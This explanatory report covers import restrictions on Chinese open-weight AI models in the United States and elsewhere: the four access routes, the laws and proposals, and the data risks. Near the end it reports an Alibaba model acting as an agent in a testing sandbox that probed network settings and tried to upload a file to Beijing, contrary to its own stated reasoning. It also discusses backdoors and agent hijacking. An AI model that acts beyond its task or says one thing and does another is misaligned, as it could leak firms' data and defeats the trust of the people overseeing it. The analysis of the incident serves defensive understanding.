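# Import restrictions on foreign AI models and the firms that depend on them

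## What does it mean to restrict imports of an AI model?

An import restriction on AI models is a rule that limits the use, hosting or purchase of foreign-built models within a country. A government might forbid its own agencies to use such a model, order cloud companies to stop offering it, or even ban private firms from running it. The current debate is mainly about American use of Chinese models. Chinese developers publish very capable models as files that anyone can download, and American companies have adopted them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) ended a seven-month investigation with a joint report that likens this adoption to the spread of telecom equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Washington had still imposed no blanket ban by mid-October.

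The word "import" comes from trade in goods, and it fits a model badly. The reason lies in what a model is.

### Weights, and who holds them

The language model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), defines them as "the learned parameters determining how models process information". During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The weights can then stay fixed. Anyone with a copy of them and a fairly short program that sets out how to combine them has the model.

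A program runs a model by turning the user's text into numbers and combining them with the model's weights through multiplication and addition. This produces a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The program picks a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the process. No step requires contact with the developer. Running a model does require memory and fast chips, but the amounts vary enormously. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download. Analysts expect few users to run it on their own hardware, according to *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals with US Tech Giants*, in Outlook Business. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 0.6 billion parameters, and models of about that size can run on a phone.

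Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Developers of closed models keep them on their own servers or those of a licensed host, and customers use the models through an app or an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another). Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe a gradient between these extremes and point out that few developers also share their training data and training code, which many people consider necessary for a model to be called "open source".

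For a government, the practical difference between a closed model and a published one is that only the closed model can be switched off for everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. More than 200 companies conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft in defence of published models.

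Five Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025, when the release of its R1 model set off a fall in the chip maker Nvidia's shares that was the largest one-day loss of market value any US company had suffered. Alibaba, a technology conglomerate and China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen models in many sizes. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Trend Hunter's *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at about $4 billion in late 2025 and at $20 billion by May 2026, when it raised a further $2 billion. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, is partly funded by state entities and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is another fast-growing startup. The House chairmen named it with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot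 when they opened their inquiry, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly.

### Four routes to an American user

A Chinese model can reach an American user in four ways, and a restriction has something different to take hold of in each.

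| Route | Who holds the user's data | Who gets paid | What an authority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer | The app, the connection, the payments |
| An American cloud company that hosts the weights | The host | The host, and the developer if its licence demands a share | The host's offer of the model, and its payments to the developer |
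| The firm's own machines | The firm | Nobody, in most cases, for the model itself | New downloads from American sites; the firm's use, if the authority learns of it |
| A product built on a derivative model | The product's vendor or the vendor's host | The vendor, and the developer if its licence demands it | Sale of the product, if the authority knows what is inside |

Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about late parcels and refunds, and its engineers like Qwen.

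The quickest way for the shop to use Qwen is to open an account with Alibaba and connect its website to the model through the API. Customers' messages, including any names, addresses or order numbers in them, then go to servers that Alibaba runs, and Alibaba bills the shop. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the developer typically controls data sent this way, and that the data may physically travel to China, where the government could access it by legal or extralegal means. An authority that wants to stop this can treat it like any other foreign online service. It can tell app stores to drop an app, network operators to block an address and banks to refuse a payment. China uses its national firewall to keep American AI services out, as Lohn (2026) noted in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission.

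The shop could rent the same model from an American company instead. Hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run models with published weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon's Bedrock service, offered DeepSeek's latest model. The customers' messages would go to the host under the host's contract, and Alibaba would receive none of them.

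Whether the developer earns anything from this arrangement depends on the licence. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment, so a company that hosts Qwen3 owes Alibaba nothing. Moonshot has moved away from such terms. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked only for attribution, and only from very large commercial users. The licence for Kimi K3, quoted in Willison (2026), requires any business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once the combined revenue of the business and its affiliates passes $20 million over twelve months. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that line, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. China Economic Review (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in August 2026 Moonshot was asking Amazon, Google and Microsoft for up to 30%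 of what they would earn from K3. The talks were still at an early stage.

Access through an American host is probably the easiest route to close. The host has a public catalogue, so an official can easily check whether it has obeyed an order to remove a model. The hosts know this, and Amazon, Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks all signed the open letter.

A third possibility is that the shop's engineers download the Qwen weights from a site such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and install them on the shop's own computers. The customers' messages then stay on those computers. Alibaba gets no data or money, and has no particular reason to know that the shop exists. Privacy is one of the attractions. Lohn told the commission that major US companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers, whereas a closed American model would require them to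 send sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

The best-documented real case, Airbnb's customer-support assistant, falls between renting and owning. Airbnb runs its own customised versions of Qwen on a US service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The company told investigators that it had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, responded to lawmakers' concern about data in Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026), saying, "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies." The committees largely accept this, agreeing that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the model runs on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).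 They still object that a model's developer influences every answer through its priorities and choices, wherever the model runs.

An authority has far fewer ways to restrict a model that the shop runs on its own machines. It could order Hugging Face to take the files down, which would stop new downloads from that site but leave existing copies in place. To go further, it would have to prohibit using the model, and then find out what firms are running inside their own networks.

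The shop might also end up with Qwen without having chosen it, by buying a customer-service product from an American software company. That company trained Qwen's weights further on support conversations (fine-tuning) and sells the result, a derivative model, under a different name. Alibaba counts more than 170,000 models based on Qwen, according to The Wire China. The messages go to the software company or the cloud it rents, the shop pays the software company, and Alibaba again gets nothing unless its licence provides otherwise.

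Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base model. An authority can forbid the sale of such a product only after establishing its provenance, the record of which earlier models it comes from. That record is often hard to reconstruct.

The customer with the late parcel could get much the same answer by any of the four routes and could not tell which one was used. But the arguments for a restriction apply more strongly to some routes than to others. Concern about data in Chinese hands is a strong argument against using the developer's own API and a fairly weak one against running a copy on an American server, which is why Chesky and his critics could each be right about a different route. A rule that stopped payments to Chinese developers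 would affect the API and American hosts of Kimi K3, but not a shop that had already downloaded Qwen3. Anyone who proposes to "ban Chinese AI" therefore has to specify which of these arrangements should end.

### Why the border is the wrong place to look

People easily confuse import restrictions with export controls, which are better known. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. They keep a country's own technology from going abroad. The US government has used them against Chinese AI for years, mostly on chips, and tightened them again in November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) describes the new rules as limits on remote access to advanced US chips and servers.

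An export control works because someone inside the country still has the product and can refuse to send it. Nvidia can decline to ship a chip, and Anthropic could turn off its models in June. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withhold them, which defeats an export control and makes an import restriction harder to enforce. American rule-makers acknowledged this in the export rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted weights that developers had released to the public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. With an import restriction, the developer is outside the government's reach and has already released the model, so the government can regulate only the people at home who use, host, buy or sell it.

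Import restrictions are sometimes confused with export controls such as the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), summarising the news site Axios, says that putting Chinese laboratories on the list would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems too strong, because Zhipu is already on the list and the weights of its newest model are still public. The listing governs what Americans send to Zhipu. It may well make a cautious company's lawyers nervous about using Zhipu's models, but Americans can still download the weights.

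Customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect when a model is imported. A telecom radio arrives at a port in a container, with a declaration that states its value and names the importer. A model arrives over an ordinary encrypted connection and looks like any other large data transfer. In many cases it is free, so there is no invoice. It only has to cross the border once, because after the first copy is on an American server, every further copy is a domestic transfer between Americans. The two House committees similarly contrast a radio on a cell tower, which a crew can find and remove, with a model, which a company can download once, adapt, rename and build into other products.

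Even an inspector who has a model's file would need a definition of "foreign", because firms in different countries can contribute to the same model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training existing models to reason like R1, and some of those were Llama models from the American company Meta. Composer 2 has a Chinese base model and further training by an American firm. A rule on foreign models has to specify which of these combinations, if any, it covers.

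## Which restrictions exist, and what wider bans have been proposed?

No American law stops a private company from using a Chinese model in its own business. The US rules in force apply to public bodies and the firms that sell to them, and most of these rules concern one developer, DeepSeek. Since January 2025, senators, House committee chairmen and several parts of the administration have proposed wider restrictions. By early December 2026, none of the proposals aimed at private use had taken effect.

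### Rules already in force

The first restrictions by American governments were on DeepSeek's chatbot app. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned it from state-issued devices at the end of January 2025, when it was at the top of the download charts. New York and Virginia did the same in February, and the Navy and NASA gave their staff similar instructions. These early rules cover the developer's own service, so a ban on the app does not clearly apply when a state agency rents a DeepSeek model from an American host.

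Federal rules have since become broader. The defence authorisation act that President Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order, dated July 24, 2026 and published in the Federal Register on October 20, covers civilian agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once and must remove DeepSeek products from their existing systems, though they can ask for exceptions and the order does not apply to national security systems. The order is based on a 2018 procurement law under which a council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it.

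The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it reaches well beyond the app. A software company that sells agencies a document-search tool built on a retrained DeepSeek model would have to replace the model, even if the tool runs in Virginia and sends nothing abroad. Which other products the phrase covers is less clear. A product built on one of DeepSeek's retrained Llama models, for instance, derives from both an American model and a Chinese one. On a very broad reading, the phrase would even cover a product whose engineers had asked a DeepSeek model to write some of the code.

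The DeepSeek order does not cover other Chinese developers, so it would not have prevented a US government website from using an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed federal regulations. Reuters reported that use in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

Within hours, China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harm Chinese interests, according to Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the paper that the order would raise costs for US agencies but do little to slow the spread of Chinese models, because anyone can download and run them. The House committees that want tighter rules describe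 the difficulty of stopping that spread in much the same way, though an analyst in a state newspaper has reason to play down an American ban.

Outside the United States, the measures against DeepSeek also date mostly from early 2025, and several came from privacy regulators. On January 30, 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator had new downloads suspended from mid-February until April 28, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy terms. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful and left them to decide whether to remove it from their German stores. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from the public sector in February, and the Czech government did the same in July. None of these measures stops an ordinary company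 from running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines.

China's own rule is much wider. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. The content must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a provider was to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers were acceptable. Under the same guidance, providers who built on someone else's foundation model were to choose one already on file with the regulator.

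The approval requirement formally applies to Chinese and foreign services alike, but Lohn told the congressional commission that in practice China has banned American models. He traced the policy partly to a fear that an AI system can carry its designer's worldview, or even contain triggers that its developer can use. American supporters of a restriction raise similar concerns about Qwen and Kimi. Unlike the broadest American proposal, the Chinese measures have a large exemption for companies and laboratories that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese manufacturer that runs Llama on its own servers for its own staff, for example, would not need approval.

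### The proposals of 2025

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced that proposal on January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act contains a true import ban, which would prohibit anyone from importing AI "technology or intellectual property developed or produced in the People's Republic of China" starting 180 days after enactment. Other clauses would forbid exports of American AI to China and research collaboration with Chinese institutions. Unlawful imports would carry the penalties in export-control law, under which a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

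The import clause applies to everyone, so an engineer who downloads Qwen from a server in China for a weekend project would violate it just as a cloud company would. But it forbids only importation, so read literally, it would let a company keep copying Qwen3 from one American server to another indefinitely. A court might read the clause more broadly, but Hawley would have done better to forbid use or sale if he wanted to eliminate existing copies. The words "intellectual property", on the other hand, are too broad, because they could plausibly cover a Chinese research paper. The bill has not passed, and later proposals have mostly targeted buyers, hosts and payments rather than imports.

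In June 2025, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. A bipartisan pair of senators introduced a companion bill. The act would have the federal council behind the DeepSeek order keep a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Government agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, except for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A developer could get off the list by proving that no adversary government controls it. When DHS acted against DeepSeek, Moolenaar welcomed the order and said that his bill, "if passed", would extend the exclusion to all foreign adversary models (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). That would include the Alibaba model on the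 regulations website.

S. 765, a Senate bill from the same year, would ban executive agencies from using DeepSeek. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* reports that the White House budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing it. The ban covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company that High Flyer owns. A DeepSeek model on Amazon's servers is arguably neither an application nor a service from High Flyer, so the bill might not cover it. The DHS order closed this gap for civilian agencies without legislation.

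The administration was meanwhile considering measures that would have affected private companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four of them, all from 2025 and all on the word of unnamed sources:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about threats from Chinese laboratories.
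- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for a breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

The advisory would have prohibited nothing, although a warning from the National Security Agency can be enough for a bank's lawyers to reject a model. The executive order would probably have worked as a ban on hosting, even though it sounds like a compromise. No cloud company can guarantee that any large model, even an American one, is secure, and few would accept open-ended liability for a product that a competitor could offer from another country. Restrictions are also easiest to enforce on hosting, so the order was perhaps the most consequential of the four. A company that ran Qwen on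 its own machines might have escaped it, depending on what the drafters meant by "host".

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation killed all four, according to Axios.

### From Kimi K3 to the House report

Washington was again discussing restrictions on companies before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On July 8, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the government was unhappy about American firms turning to Chinese models to cut costs. Within days of K3's release, Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. By then, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and an important opponent of the 2025 measures, had left, national security hawks had become more vocal, and concern about cyberattacks had grown.

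One of Axios's sources expected a "slower and more durable" mix of procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on American companies, rather than a ban. That is largely what happened over the next four months.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) had already reported in April on a draft bill from Representative Bill Huizenga. Under the bill, officials would have to name the Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and consider blacklisting them or using emergency economic powers. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* identifies the bill as the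 Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the possible targets.

Sanctions of this kind punish a developer for its conduct and do not address whether its model is safe to use. Their effect on American users would depend heavily on the model's licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with its developer, which they could hardly do if the developer were sanctioned, so K3 would probably disappear from the big American clouds. Qwen3's licence is freer, and a host that already has the weights could argue that it has no dealings with Alibaba. Treasury had imposed no such sanctions by late November, when AsiaOne carried Reuters' account of the administration's position.

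The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reported that by late July the White House and Congress were weighing several proposals to ban or severely limit models like K3, and that Silicon Valley overwhelmingly opposed them. The formal actions taken in those weeks were narrower. The DHS order on DeepSeek is dated July 24, and on July 31 the two House chairmen extended their investigation to DoorDash.

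A September bill would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It would not require anyone to stop using any model. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber-defence agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese developers. The advisory revived one of the ideas from 2025, but the allegations that Bot Mutiny reports from it concern the copying of American models, not the risk to a firm that runs a Chinese one.

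Despite fears that it would, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October. The other responses Zhou describes are technical defences at the American laboratories, procurement bans, and support for American open models.

The newest idea is to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters reported on November 18 that Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had momentum or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar called disclosure "an important step" and added that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own infrastructure.

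Diplomacy probably explains some of this caution. China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington in late September, and Trump met him again in Shenzhen on November 19. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes Trump's tone at that meeting as notably warm. The House chairmen published their report hours after Trump landed back in the United States.

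### What the House committees recommend

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, had opened their investigation harshly. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) charges that the two companies' choice of Chinese models would "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". The letter to DoorDash three months later was milder, and the chairmen recognised in it that firms may choose these models because they are capable, cheaper and more customisable, according to the Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). By November, in the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees were also asking whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive or proprietary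 American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

The report of November 20 makes 12 recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. It would not ban Chinese models from American business. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Bot Mutiny describe the main measures:

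- an American open-weight AI initiative;
- a provenance standard for models;
- an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models and other components inside a product;
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models;
- a bar on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process;
- a bar on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure.

Only the two bars forbid anything. The federal one resembles the No Adversarial AI Act but would also cover contractors' work for the government. A consulting firm could not use Qwen to draft a report for the Department of Energy, but could presumably still use it for a private client. Contractors would have to keep the two kinds of work separate, which is easy for a consultant with two projects but harder for a software company that sells the same product to every customer.

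The infrastructure bar is harder to assess because its reach depends largely on the meaning of "high-risk". The US government counts sixteen sectors as critical infrastructure, including financial services, information technology, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities such as hotels. If "high-risk functions" means the controls of a power grid or a water plant, the bar would affect few of the uses that the committees investigated, and Airbnb could keep its customer-support assistant as it is. But the language of April 2026, which described that assistant as a threat to critical infrastructure, suggests that the term could be interpreted much more broadly.

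On the day of the report, the chairmen also asked Trump for two measures that don't require a ban: giving developers of American open-weight models access to federal computing resources, and having agencies use those developers' products. They argued that agency use would make private companies more confident in the products.

The table is current as of early December 2026. "All four routes" means the developer's own app or API, an American host, the firm's own machines, and a product built on a derivative model.

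| Measure | Who is bound | Routes it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State device bans (Texas, New York, Virginia) | State agencies and staff | DeepSeek's own app | Issued in early 2025 |
| Defence authorisation act | The Pentagon | DeepSeek's AI on Pentagon systems | Signed December 2025 |
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies, and suppliers' products | All four, for DeepSeek only | In force; public since October 20, 2026 |
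| Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own app | Italy: ordered January 2025; South Korea: ended April 2025 |
| Public-sector bans in Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic | Public bodies | Mainly DeepSeek's own products and services | Issued in 2025 |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of AI services to the public in mainland China | Apps, APIs and products for the public; not internal use | In force since August 2023 |
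| Hawley's import ban | Everyone in the United States | All four, but only where something is imported | Introduced January 2025; not passed |
| S. 765 | Federal executive agencies | DeepSeek's own app and services | Introduced 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal executive agencies | All four, for listed AI | Not passed as of October 19, 2026 |
| Four administration measures of 2025 | Mostly American hosts and users | Varied; hosting most of all | Dropped in 2025; interest revived in July 2026 |
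| Huizenga's model-theft bill | Chinese and Russian firms that copy American models | Chiefly payments and agreements with the developer | Before a House committee in April 2026 |
| Treasury sanctions | Americans who deal with a sanctioned developer | Chiefly payments and agreements with the developer | Threatened July 2026; not imposed |
| September bill on American open models | Nobody has to stop using a model | None | Advanced in Congress, September 2026 |
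| Website disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Potentially all four, but prohibits none | Under discussion, November 2026 |
| House report's two bars | Agencies, contractors, operators of high-risk infrastructure | All four, within those uses | Recommended November 20, 2026 |

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of restrictions have different aims. Moolenaar and Garbarino worry about dependence and hidden influence, and would start with the government's own systems. Bessent has threatened sanctions over theft, and in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". A developer that had copied nothing would have no reason to fear Bessent's sanctions but could still be put on Moolenaar's list. Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish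 Washington think tank, blames the buyers. He told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always" ignore security and safety for a lower price. If he is right, advisories and voluntary disclosure will change little. But Montgomery also valued the House report because it explained what the United States risks by not competing seriously in cheap open models, and that risk is as much a reason to subsidise American models as to ban foreign ones.

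People often confuse two industry letters from the same week of July. The Little Tech Association, whose name uses Silicon Valley's term for startups, issued its letter on July 22. The larger industry letter, which Microsoft hosts, followed on July 24. Amazon, Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks signed the July 24 letter, not the startups' letter, and it is wrong to describe the longer list of signatories as representing small firms. Those four companies host Chinese models, so they have a direct commercial interest in defeating a hosting ban and first-hand knowledge of what their customers would lose.

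On the Sunday after K3's release, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, attacked the idea of a ban. He wrote that the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly in model revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios says OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a ban. One of its sources said that leading laboratories or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months.

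That comes from a single unnamed source, described as close to an administration in which Sacks's side had been losing ground. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a commercial motive, since a customer who cannot use Kimi may well buy Claude or GPT, but that does not show what they asked for. Axios itself attributes a different position to them, long-standing support for safety regimes that in some cases include licensing. A licensing regime could restrict any sufficiently capable model, including an American open-weight one, whereas an import restriction would not apply to the American model and might even help its developer by removing cheaper competition.

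## Can a Chinese model leak data or hide a backdoor?

A Chinese developer receives whatever people type into its own app or API, but nothing from a copy of its weights on an American server unless somebody has connected that copy to tools that can send data out. Backdoors are harder to rule out, because hidden behaviour would be part of the weights and would be copied with them. Researchers have planted backdoors in their own models many times, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted one in a model it released.

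### What reaches China by each route

Using the developer's own app or API exposes the most data, because the developer receives every message the model answers. Most of the evidence on how Chinese developers treat such data concerns DeepSeek's app and website in early 2025. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek collected users' chat histories, device details and typing patterns and sent them to China. DeepSeek's privacy policy disclosed both practices.

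The committee also linked DeepSeek to China Mobile, a state-owned operator that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected to China Mobile, though the committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data went there. South Korea's privacy regulator established that DeepSeek had passed the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek stopped these transfers in April 2025.

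Independent testers mostly found carelessness. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. A week later NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without encryption and protected other data with an obsolete cipher whose key was inside the app. Anyone on the same café network could have read the unencrypted data.

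DeepSeek may well have fixed these faults since, but Chinese security and intelligence laws still let the government order DeepSeek and Alibaba to hand over customers' prompts. American developers also keep prompts, and an American court can order them to hand some over, but the Chinese government's power has fewer limits and no independent court can block its orders. A firm whose prompts contain trade secrets or customers' personal details therefore has good reason to avoid the Chinese developers' own APIs.

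None of it applies to an American host, which keeps customers' messages on its own servers. The separate agreement that Moonshot demands from large hosts of Kimi K3 may complicate this slightly, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that customers might never see its terms. A revenue-sharing deal requires the host to report sales totals, which are much less sensitive than messages. Still, a worried customer could reasonably ask the host to promise in writing that it shares nothing more.

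When a firm runs a Chinese model on its own machines, its data stays with the firm. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in KrASIA's *Why open weight AI is the new frontier* that a transfer of user data to Beijing "simply cannot happen" in this setup. A file of weights is a list of numbers, which cannot open a network connection. But some older file formats can carry a program that runs when the file is opened, and some models come with extra code from the developer. A firm can avoid these ordinary software risks by choosing a format that holds only numbers and by reading the code before running it.

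If a product is built on a derivative model, whether the buyer's data reaches a Chinese developer depends on the vendor. Nothing reaches Alibaba if the vendor runs a retrained Qwen on American servers, but a product that quietly calls a Chinese developer's API sends that developer everything in those calls. The product looks the same in both cases, so the buyer has to ask where the model runs as well as who built it.

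The House committees conceded this about American servers in November 2026, IANS reported. The April 2025 findings therefore support restrictions on the developer's own service, but they give almost no support to a ban on American hosts or on a firm's private copy, which would need a different argument.

### What changes when the model can act

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out some of this text as commands, such as searching a folder, running a program or contacting a web address. Miller's statement is true of the model alone, but an agent with an open internet connection can send a firm's data anywhere, even if the firm didn't ask it to.

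The Canadian AI company Cohere reported such a case on October 26, 2026, in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. The company says that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest models, tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing from inside Cohere's sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The model's task was to write a rule for catching malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model first looked through a temporary folder, the network configuration and the file-transfer programs available on the machine. It then tried to send a short test text to Alibaba's cloud, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet.

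Researchers soon suggested that the incident, which at first seemed to prove critics of Chinese models right, could have been an accident of training. Developers train agents on many simulated tasks and reward them for completing each one. If Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model could learn to do the same where it made no sense. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said his company's own models had picked up strange habits in training.

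Check Point, a security firm, tried to distinguish between these explanations by replaying the incident 64 times, each time letting the model complete the unfinished command (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some invalid and some apparently on the local machine (*The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). A spy would want stolen data to arrive at an address the spy controls, so this is fairly good evidence against a fixed, planted destination. It is weaker evidence about the original decision to upload. As Wes points out, the replays began after the model had started to use a tool, so they cannot show how often the model would take that step unprompted.

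Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000. Its other tests are harder to interpret, because Cohere wrote the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it. Bot Mutiny notes that at one step of this procedure the share of answers containing a web address jumped from 4% to 92%, which reflects the procedure more than Qwen. Cohere sells its own models to governments and would gain if they grew warier of free Chinese ones, but it also released its raw records, which let others challenge its account. One initial sceptic who went through them found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, and no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

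Even the innocent explanation should worry a firm that uses agents. At a rate of one in 100,000, a company whose agents made a million calls a day would see about ten such attempts. An upload to an invented address is still a leak if somebody owns the address or registers it later. Wes advises firms not to give this model broad freedom to act until someone has investigated further, and that seems right.

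Limiting a model's tools and network connections reduces the risk, wherever the model comes from. If the shop's Qwen assistant can only look up orders and issue refunds, it cannot upload a file, however it was trained. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop is much more exposed because it often has permission to run any command, but the engineer can block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved addresses. This also helps against agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in the material that an agent reads.

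### How training can hide a behaviour

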